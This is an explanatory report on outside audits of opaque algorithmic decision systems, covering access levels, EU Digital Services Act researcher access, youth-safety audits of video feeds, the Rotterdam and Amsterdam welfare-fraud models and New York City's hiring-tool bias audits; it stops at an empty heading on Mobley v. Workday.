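# External Audit and Researcher Access to Data for Opaque AI Decision Systems

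## What an outside auditor needs to see, and the ways to see it

In an external audit of an AI decision system, people outside the company or agency that runs it examine how it behaves and whom it affects. These systems include ranking systems, which choose and order the posts, videos, links or answers a user sees, as well as scores that flag people for fraud checks, tools that sort job applicants, and large general-purpose AI models. The auditors may be academics, journalists, civil-society groups, accountancy firms or specialist testers. They all depend on access because the operator holds most of the evidence. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) makes some of that access a legal right.

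A system is opaque when the people it affects, and outsiders generally, cannot see its inputs, rules or effects. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell separates three sources of opacity in systems such as search engines, credit scoring and card-fraud detection. Companies and states keep some things secret on purpose. Most people lack the technical training to understand what is disclosed. Machine learning, at the scale operators use it, produces rules that are hard to follow even for someone with the code and the training. A court order can end secrecy and a hired expert can make up for missing training, but neither does much to make machine-learned rules easier to follow.

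Social media feeds add two more difficulties. Each user gets a different feed, so there is no single output to inspect, and operators keep changing the ranking. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the app reproduced poorly and that their findings held only for a short time. Researchers can also miss changes made while they are studying the system. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) report that, during a joint study with academics around the 2020 US election, Meta did not disclose temporary ranking changes that made its platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were.

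### Four kinds of access

Black-box access means an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With a chatbot, the input is a prompt and the output is an answer. With a video feed, the input is an account's declared age, searches and watch time on each clip, and the output is the next clip.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as scores, logs, documentation or a version of a model without its safety filters. White-box access lets the auditor examine the system's code, learned parameters (weights) and internal computations.

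In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) take these three terms from software testing and add "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, development methods, deployment details and the developer's own test results. For a platform or a public agency, the useful part is access to internal documents and staff. This overlaps with grey-box access, since a manual that comes with a log file is also a document. Unlike such a manual, internal papers record what the operator measured, knew and decided.

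Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice, whatever its internal design. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, that the choice of inputs biases the result, and that a developer who knows the tests can fix the tested cases without fixing the underlying flaw. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes graded access levels, with black-box testing as the lowest.

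### One question put to a video feed

To find out whether a video feed shows more self-harm content to 14-year-olds than to adults, an auditor compares the two groups' exposure rates. If the feed serves *n* videos to an age group in a month and *s* of them contain self-harm content, that group's exposure rate is *s*/*n*.

Only internal data, which the company alone holds, give the answer directly. Exposure logs by age record which account received which video, so they contain both *s* and *n* once someone has labelled the videos. Ranking scores, which the system uses to order candidate videos for a user, would show whether the same self-harm clip ranks higher for a 14-year-old. Experiments in which the company gives randomly chosen groups different versions of the feed would show how much of the exposure comes from the ranking. Public data, such as posts and like counts, settle none of this,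 since a like count doesn't show the ages of the people who saw the post.

Researchers with black-box access therefore open test accounts (also called sock puppets), declare an age for each, let a script scroll, and record what the platform serves. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) did this using accounts with declared ages of 13 and 18. When the accounts scrolled without searching, 15% of the videos YouTube served to the 13-year-old accounts were harmful, against 8.17% for the 18-year-old accounts. On TikTok the figures were 7.83% and 5.67%. But the study used only one account for each combination of age and scrolling style on each of these two platforms, and the researchers had set the parental controls on the YouTube child accounts to the loosest option.

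Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found a different pattern using ten accounts aged 13 and ten just over 18, all registered in Italy. The median share of harmful videos was 2.3% for the younger accounts and 3.4% for the adult accounts, so there was little difference and, if anything, the adult accounts were shown more. They used a language model to label the videos from their written descriptions. In a sample that people also labelled, about four in ten of the videos the model flagged were not harmful.

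Neither study answers the question about self-harm, because both pooled it with violence, hate speech and other content. Self-harm videos are rare, which makes a difference between age groups much harder to detect. Suppose self-harm appears in one of every 1,000 videos shown to adults and two of every 1,000 shown to 14-year-olds, a difference that would matter to any parent. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, a researcher would need roughly 24,000 videos per age group to detect it reliably. In practice the number would be higher, because videos in one account's feed are not independent draws. Xue and colleagues had about 3,500 per group.

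The results of an audit that uses scripted accounts also depend on how the script behaves. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026 and collected 8,727 videos. Each account first searched either for expressions of distress or for help with depression. Some accounts then lingered 25 seconds longer on mental-health videos, some skipped them, and some watched everything briefly. Mental-health content grew to about 45% of the feed for the lingering accounts and stayed between roughly 11% and 20% for the others. The initial search made little difference to the overall share, and some suicide and self-harm content appeared in every group.

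So watching behaviour can change a feed by far more than the age gaps in the other two studies. Two scripts that behave identically isolate the effect of the declared age, but they cannot reproduce how real 14-year-olds watch. If teenagers linger on different things than adults do, their real exposure may differ even where the system ignores age. For a personalised feed, the claim that black-box results are faithful to the system in practice therefore holds only for what the system serves to the simulated user.

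With grey-box access to exposure logs, an auditor can study what real users saw instead of simulating them. Meta's own staff did a study of this type on Instagram, which Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) made public from an internal document. The staff asked teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using the app, then sampled by hand what those teenagers had seen over three months. Body-focused and eating-disorder-related posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 who often felt bad saw, against 3.3% for the rest, according to *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta*, The Express Tribune's reprint of the Reuters story. An outsider with test accounts could not have made this comparison, because it links real users' feeds to their survey answers.

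The cause is still unclear, because the feed may have pushed such posts at unhappy teenagers, or unhappy teenagers may have lingered on them. The ages in the logs can also be wrong. As Eltaher and colleagues point out, platforms mostly rely on the age that users enter when they sign up, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 18 is counted as an adult, which blurs the difference between teenagers and adults.

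With white-box access, an auditor could give the ranking model the same pool of videos twice, change only the user's age, and compare the two orderings. The auditor could also examine the ranking model separately from the filter that removes unsuitable videos, which is not possible from outputs alone. The auditor still would not know what 14-year-olds saw, because that depends on their viewing histories and the videos available that day, which the code and weights do not contain. The model might also have no age field and still infer youth from viewing habits.

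Internal documents and staff can show an auditor what a company already knew. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024) describes a US complaint against TikTok that quotes internal messages calling the company's moderation metrics "largely misleading" because they leave out the content that moderators miss. The complaint also alleges that TikTok knew of significant "leakage" rates, the share of rule-breaking content that gets through, and did not disclose them. An auditor with only the published metrics could not have learned this. But plaintiffs choose documents that support their case, and the staff who wrote them may have been wrong, so an auditor would still have to check the leakage rates against the logs.

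### Five routes to access

Outsiders have reached these kinds of access in five ways, and the route largely decides how much they get to see.

- Public-records law obliges public bodies to release documents on request. It works for government systems, such as the welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam of which journalists obtained a full copy, and hardly at all for private companies.
- Voluntary company programmes give chosen researchers data on the company's terms. Some platforms told Pierri and colleagues that they would prefer a model known as "independence by permission", in which researchers state hypotheses and the platform tests them.
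- Independent collection needs no consent. Researchers run test accounts, ask users to donate their own data, or scrape, which means collecting public pages by program. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, describe such work before the DSA as taking place in a legal grey zone, with a risk of retaliation.
- Legal rights for researchers oblige a company to hand over data to people who meet set conditions. The DSA is the main example.
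- Hired or appointed auditors get access through a contract or an official mandate. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the DSA requires a yearly audit of the largest platforms.

### The Digital Services Act in outline

The DSA puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, drew on the risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines for its second yearly report on the subject.

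Four articles of the legal text published by the Council of the EU (2022) matter most for outside scrutiny. Under Article 34, each company must assess the systemic risks from its own service, including its ranking systems, at least once a year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, which may include changing the ranking system or checking users' ages. Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit, and Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to data. Researchers can get public data under Article 40(12), and internal data under Article 40(4) only after an authority has vetted them and their project.

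Systemic risk is the term on which all of this turns. The DSA fills it in with a list:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including the rights of the child;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The question about self-harm videos fits the last group and probably the second. (The EU's AI Act uses the same term differently, for severe risks from the most capable AI models.) Seiling and colleagues note that critics find the category vague, and that the companies have a key role in interpreting it because they write the risk assessments. The category also limits research to risks in the EU, though the researchers may work anywhere.

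Each EU country has a national coordinator, the authority that applies the DSA there. For internal data, the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on the researcher's application and sends the company the request. Most very large platforms have that base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles much of this work.

### Research, audit and inspection

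The DSA provides for three forms of scrutiny, which differ in who controls them. They are easy to confuse because each may involve the same logs and engineers.

| | Research | Audit | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The researcher, within the limits of systemic risk in the EU | The law: did the company meet its DSA duties? | The Commission |
| Who pays | The researcher's institution or funders, whom the application must name | The audited company | The authority |
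| Who may publish | The researcher, who must make the results free to read | The company, which must publish the report but may leave out confidential information | The Commission |

An auditor under Article 37 has a right to "all relevant data and premises", far more than most researchers will get. But the auditor works for the company being audited, since the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines an auditing organisation as one that the audited provider "has contracted". The auditor produces an opinion on compliance, and could conclude that a company's measures for minors satisfy Article 35 without publishing the exposure rates for 14-year-olds and adults. If the coordinator approves the project, a researcher can request those two rates and must publish them.

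Inspectors have the strongest powers. Commission officials may enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and demand explanations of its algorithms. A company that refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover, and the maximum for breaching the DSA itself is 6%. But regulators may use the data they obtain under Article 40 only to check compliance with the DSA, and they must protect trade secrets in doing so.

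## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model: a full copy obtained by journalists

The DSA covers online services and does not provide access to the systems of a city's welfare office. Journalists used public-records law to examine how Rotterdam chose welfare recipients for fraud investigations, and obtained white-box access to the model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published the results in March 2023 with the magazine WIRED and several Dutch partners.

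### More than 100 requests

Over two years, the reporters sent more than 100 requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Authorities typically objected that disclosure would help fraudsters or expose proprietary technology. Denmark's benefits agency released heavily redacted documents, which the reporters describe in the Pulitzer Center's *How Denmark's Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023). CNAF, the family branch of the French welfare system, sent source code with the variables blacked out, and an appeal failed, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*.

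Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that they contacted dozens of cities and only Rotterdam shared its code. The city first sent the code it had used to train the model, a list of the input variables with their relative importance, its performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It released the trained model file about a year later, and only when it faced possible court action.

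Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of charts showing the distribution of each variable. The reporters found the real rows of data behind the charts in the page's source code. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data. They kept it for the analysis under restricted access, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law. Without the accidental release, they could still have scored invented people, but they could not have compared real recipients.

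### From 315 inputs to a home visit

The consultancy Accenture built the first version of the model, which Rotterdam began using in 2017. The city took over development in 2018 and retrained the model every year. The reporters obtained the version the city used in 2020 and 2021.

The model uses 315 variables about each recipient, including age, gender, district, the length of the person's last relationship and how often the person had emailed the city. Caseworkers' subjective assessments account for 54 of the variables. The software records a caseworker's written comment as 1 if the field contains any text and 0 if it is blank, so praise and criticism have the same effect on the score.

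The model is a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data, such as whether the person is female, and the results determine a number. Training adds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model combines the trees' numbers and rescales the result into a risk score between 0 and 1.

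The city trained the model on the records of 12,707 people it had already chosen to investigate, each labelled according to whether the investigation had found fraud. "Fraud" included honest mistakes, such as failing to report a change in living arrangements. So the model learned to predict whether an investigation would find a breach of the rules, deliberate or not.

The people in the training data were a poor sample of everyone on welfare. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients the city had picked at random. Only 52 were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age had by far the largest influence on the score. The city had also mixed random checks with anonymous tips and themed checks, such as investigating all the men in one postcode. If neighbours report women more often, and tips uncover more breaches than themed checks do,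 the training data will make women look riskier than they are.

Rotterdam then ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by score. Those in the top 10% could be investigated, and the city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others had their homes visited by investigators, who went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead the city to cut a person's benefits or demand large repayments.

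### Changing one attribute at a time

Braun and colleagues began by comparing real groups in the training data. They asked whether the model gave men and women the same chance of a score in the top 10%, a condition known as statistical parity:

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

A gap on this measure does not show that the model uses gender, because women and men may also differ in age, income or language. The reporters therefore made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone in one to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Each person's two scores could differ only because of the gender field. The reporters repeated this for the other variables and reran the tests on artificial data built to resemble the original.

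In principle, this test needs only black-box access, but the inputs have to be valid, so an auditor would need to know all 315 fields and the rules that link them. For example, anyone marked as a parent must have at least one child. The reporters found more than 130 such rules by studying the source code and training data.

Language had the clearest effect. When the reporters gave everyone poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had strong Dutch. Real parents were about 1.7 times over-represented among people with high scores, but changing only the number of children, so that everyone had one child, produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share. Real women scored on average 0.01 higher than real men, and the difference grew to almost 0.02 when only gender changed, so other traits were partly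 hiding the effect of gender. In that test the model flagged women about 1.25 times as often as men.

WIRED's account, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), applies the method to one person. It starts with a typical male recipient, aged 30 and born in Rotterdam, and changes him step by step into "Sara", a single mother of two who struggles to pay her bills. Rank 30,000 is the most suspicious, and recipients ranked above about 27,000 may be investigated.

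| Change to the profile | Places moved | Rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | | 16,815 |
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Sara is 242 places short of the cutoff before the last step, which adds money trouble and puts her over it. A second profile, "Yusef", is an Arabic-speaking migrant who has not passed his Dutch exam, shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and has a caseworker who doubts that he will find work. Giving the same typical man these characteristics moves him up 11,931 places, also past the cutoff.

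The ranks are approximate because Rotterdam did not give the reporters its real list. They instead simulated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city supplied, and placed the profiles among them. The size of each step also depends on the order in which the traits are changed, because the trees combine traits. Changing a different man's gender might move his rank by far more or far less.

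The evidence on accuracy came from the city's own tests, which found the model 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If this refers to the share of checks that uncover a breach, the rate would rise from 21% to about 32%, and about two in three of the people selected would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is harsher than the 50% figure supports, but by either assessment the model was a weak basis for searching someone's home.

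Rotterdam withheld the outcome of each past investigation, so the reporters could not check whether the model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men. A defender of the model could therefore argue that some groups score higher because they break the rules more often. Braun and colleagues concede that their tests cannot rule this out, but point out that recorded breaches also depend on whom the city had investigated. The defence is weaker for language, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Showing that the model uses language is enough to support that objection.

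Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, well before the story appeared. By then government-backed auditors had warned that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to another WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said Rotterdam had given "maximum insight" into the model partly to learn from others. The city was also working on a replacement but declined to share details of it.

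### Amsterdam opens a model it believed was fair

When Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for similar material in 2023, the city complied at once. It was developing Smart Check, a model to select new welfare applications for investigation, and was confident it had avoided the mistakes of earlier systems. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model built so that people can follow how it reaches a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

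Data protection law stopped Amsterdam from handing over records of real applicants. The reporters instead wrote tests that city officials ran on the real data, and the city returned only totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' method note on Amsterdam. These totals included the kind of outcome data that Rotterdam had withheld. The reporters had to trust the city not to send false numbers. They saw no sign that it did, and the results largely matched internal reports. But when the city re-ran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures.

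With outcomes available, the reporters could measure fairness in several ways. For the first version of the model, the results by nationality were:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

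The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. These figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. When these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot equalise all four measures across the groups. If it wrongly flags the same share of all applicants in each group, it wrongly flags a higher share of the blameless applicants in the group where they make up a smaller share.

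Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. To do this, it reweighted the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. Among applications that had deserved investigation, the city gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and deserving investigation.

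On earlier applications, the first model had wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. After reweighting, the two rates were nearly equal, but the gap between these groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did a gap between parents and non-parents.

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by MIT Technology Review and its partners that the Pulitzer Center republished. The pilot was meant to produce fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones,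 the opposite of the first version's bias.

Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have fixed this problem, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it, because fewer than 1,600 applications were split between groups.

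Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found a pilot with such bias very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about another year of testing. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, had opposed the model since 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that dropping the model returned Amsterdam to relying on its caseworkers, who the city's own analysis had found also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

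In its reply, the city said it had not checked for bias against parents and that national law obliges municipalities to punish mistakes. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser there, said of using AI to assess applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still credits it with judging applications better than staff and treating groups more equally. Someone who relied on the register alone would not learn how the pilot ended.

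### Why the route stops at public bodies

Public-records law worked in both cities because a public body ran the model and held the files. Spain's Supreme Court, in *Sentencia 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), describes access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public administrations. That right gives them no such claim on a company that ranks videos or sorts job applicants. Rotterdam's takeover of the model from Accenture probably also helped, because the city had its own code and data scientists by the time the reporters asked.

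When a supplier keeps control of the technology, agencies can withhold information by citing the supplier's trade secrets. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US nonprofit, obtained some agencies' contracts for the fraud-detection software Fraudcaster. The contracts promised validation tests, but when the group asked for the results, agencies withheld them as proprietary or confidential.

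Other agencies argue that disclosure would help people cheat. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused requests for three years on this ground, according to Lighthouse Reports' method note on Sweden. As a test, the reporters asked for information that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, and it called that confidential too. The argument has some force for a model's exact thresholds, which an applicant might learn to stay under, but little for results by gender or country of birth, because applicants cannot change these traits to avoid suspicion.

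After the refusal, the reporters obtained 2017 data on 6,129 investigations from the agency's supervisory body. Among parents who had made no mistake in their claims, the model was more than 1.7 times as likely to flag women as men. This time the reporters had outcomes but no model, so they could not say which inputs caused the gap. The agency replied that a wrongful selection was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It suspended the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

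Persistence and litigation have narrowed some of these exemptions. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), CNAF published the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026, having earlier refused to, while 25 organisations were asking France's highest administrative court to ban the model. The Spanish judgment concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for an electricity discount. A lower court had accepted that hiding the code protected it from attackers. The Tribunal Supremo ordered the code's release after weighing the interests on both sides, so an agency with a stronger case for secrecy could still win.

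## New York City's hiring law: required bias audits without access for researchers

Public-records requests do not give access to the software that private companies use to sort job applicants. New York City instead requires employers to have such software audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city has enforced this law, Local Law 144, since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first mandate of its kind for commercial algorithms anywhere. The law gives researchers no right to the tool, the applicants' data or the full audit, so they must rely on what employers post.

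### What the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its implementing rule define an automated employment decision tool as one that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, category or recommendation about a candidate. The tool needs an audit only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The rule limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can therefore use the same tool without an audit. Tools that search a CV database for people who have not applied for the job are also exempt.

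The duty to obtain a bias audit falls on employers and employment agencies filling jobs tied to a New York City office. The software vendor has no such duty, but it may commission an audit for its customers to use. Auditors count as independent if they had no part in building, selling or using the tool, do not work for the employer or the vendor, and have no significant financial stake in either. An audit fee evidently does not count as a stake, so the employer or vendor can pay for the audit, as platforms do in Europe. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

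The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law does not require the employer to act on a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

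### The impact ratio

Auditors must calculate two figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold.

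Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

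When a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

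#### How pooling changes the result

An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In a hypothetical example, Employer A's selections differ sharply by sex and Employer B's do not.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
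|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 250 of 500 | 230 of 500 | 0.92 |

Both employers may publish 0.92, and a woman applying to Employer A would not know about the 0.60. Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. If one employer selects 60% of all applicants and another 20%, and most men apply to the first while most women apply to the second, the pooled ratio for women can fall well below 1 even though each employer selects men and women at the same rate.

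Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Some employers' reports contained many identical figures, probably because the reports drew on the same analysis.

#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the city bars auditors from inferring it. Audits leave these people out of the calculation and report only how many there were. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several, those left out far outnumbered those counted.

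To show how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range within which a group's true selection rate could lie. If *n* known members of the group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, then

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants are of unknown race. If all 50 are Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate is 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio drops to 0.6. If the tool selected them instead, the Black selection rate is 95 ÷ 150, or 63%, and white applicants have the lower rate, for a ratio of 0.79.

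Under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is unlikely. When they instead distributed applicants whose group was unknown in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

#### What the auditor has to examine

These calculations require only a list of applicants with their group and result, so an auditor can meet the legal minimum without running the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The reporters in Rotterdam could change one trait at a time and see how the score changed, but an impact ratio cannot separate the tool's use of a trait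 from other differences between the groups. The required ratios also leave out age and disability.

An auditor may use test data when past data are too scarce, but the city sets no standards for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that had scored fake applicants with a random-number function. Such an audit would find little bias in any tool because it measures random numbers instead of the tool's scores.

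### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

For a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse work. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send by email.

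The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, have chosen not to publish its audit, or have posted the report where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City.

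Some evidence suggests that employers withhold unfavourable audits. Only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths test. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad results, since publishing them gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year.

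The later collection's results are less favorable to the tools. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, but one audit can contain dozens of ratios, so the difference from the earlier result is smaller than it seems. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. They could match 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023 with one from 2024. Some employers had posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old report.

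### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits.

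The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including issues with the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review could not have identified employers that had skipped the audit.

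In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the Comptroller had found. The refusals matter more to null compliance than the promises do, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know was used.

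The audit requirement had not changed by August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reviewed it. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Newer state laws have not adopted the audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices, though courts there may consider an employer's own bias tests as evidence.

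### Evidence through a lawsuit: Mobley v. Workday

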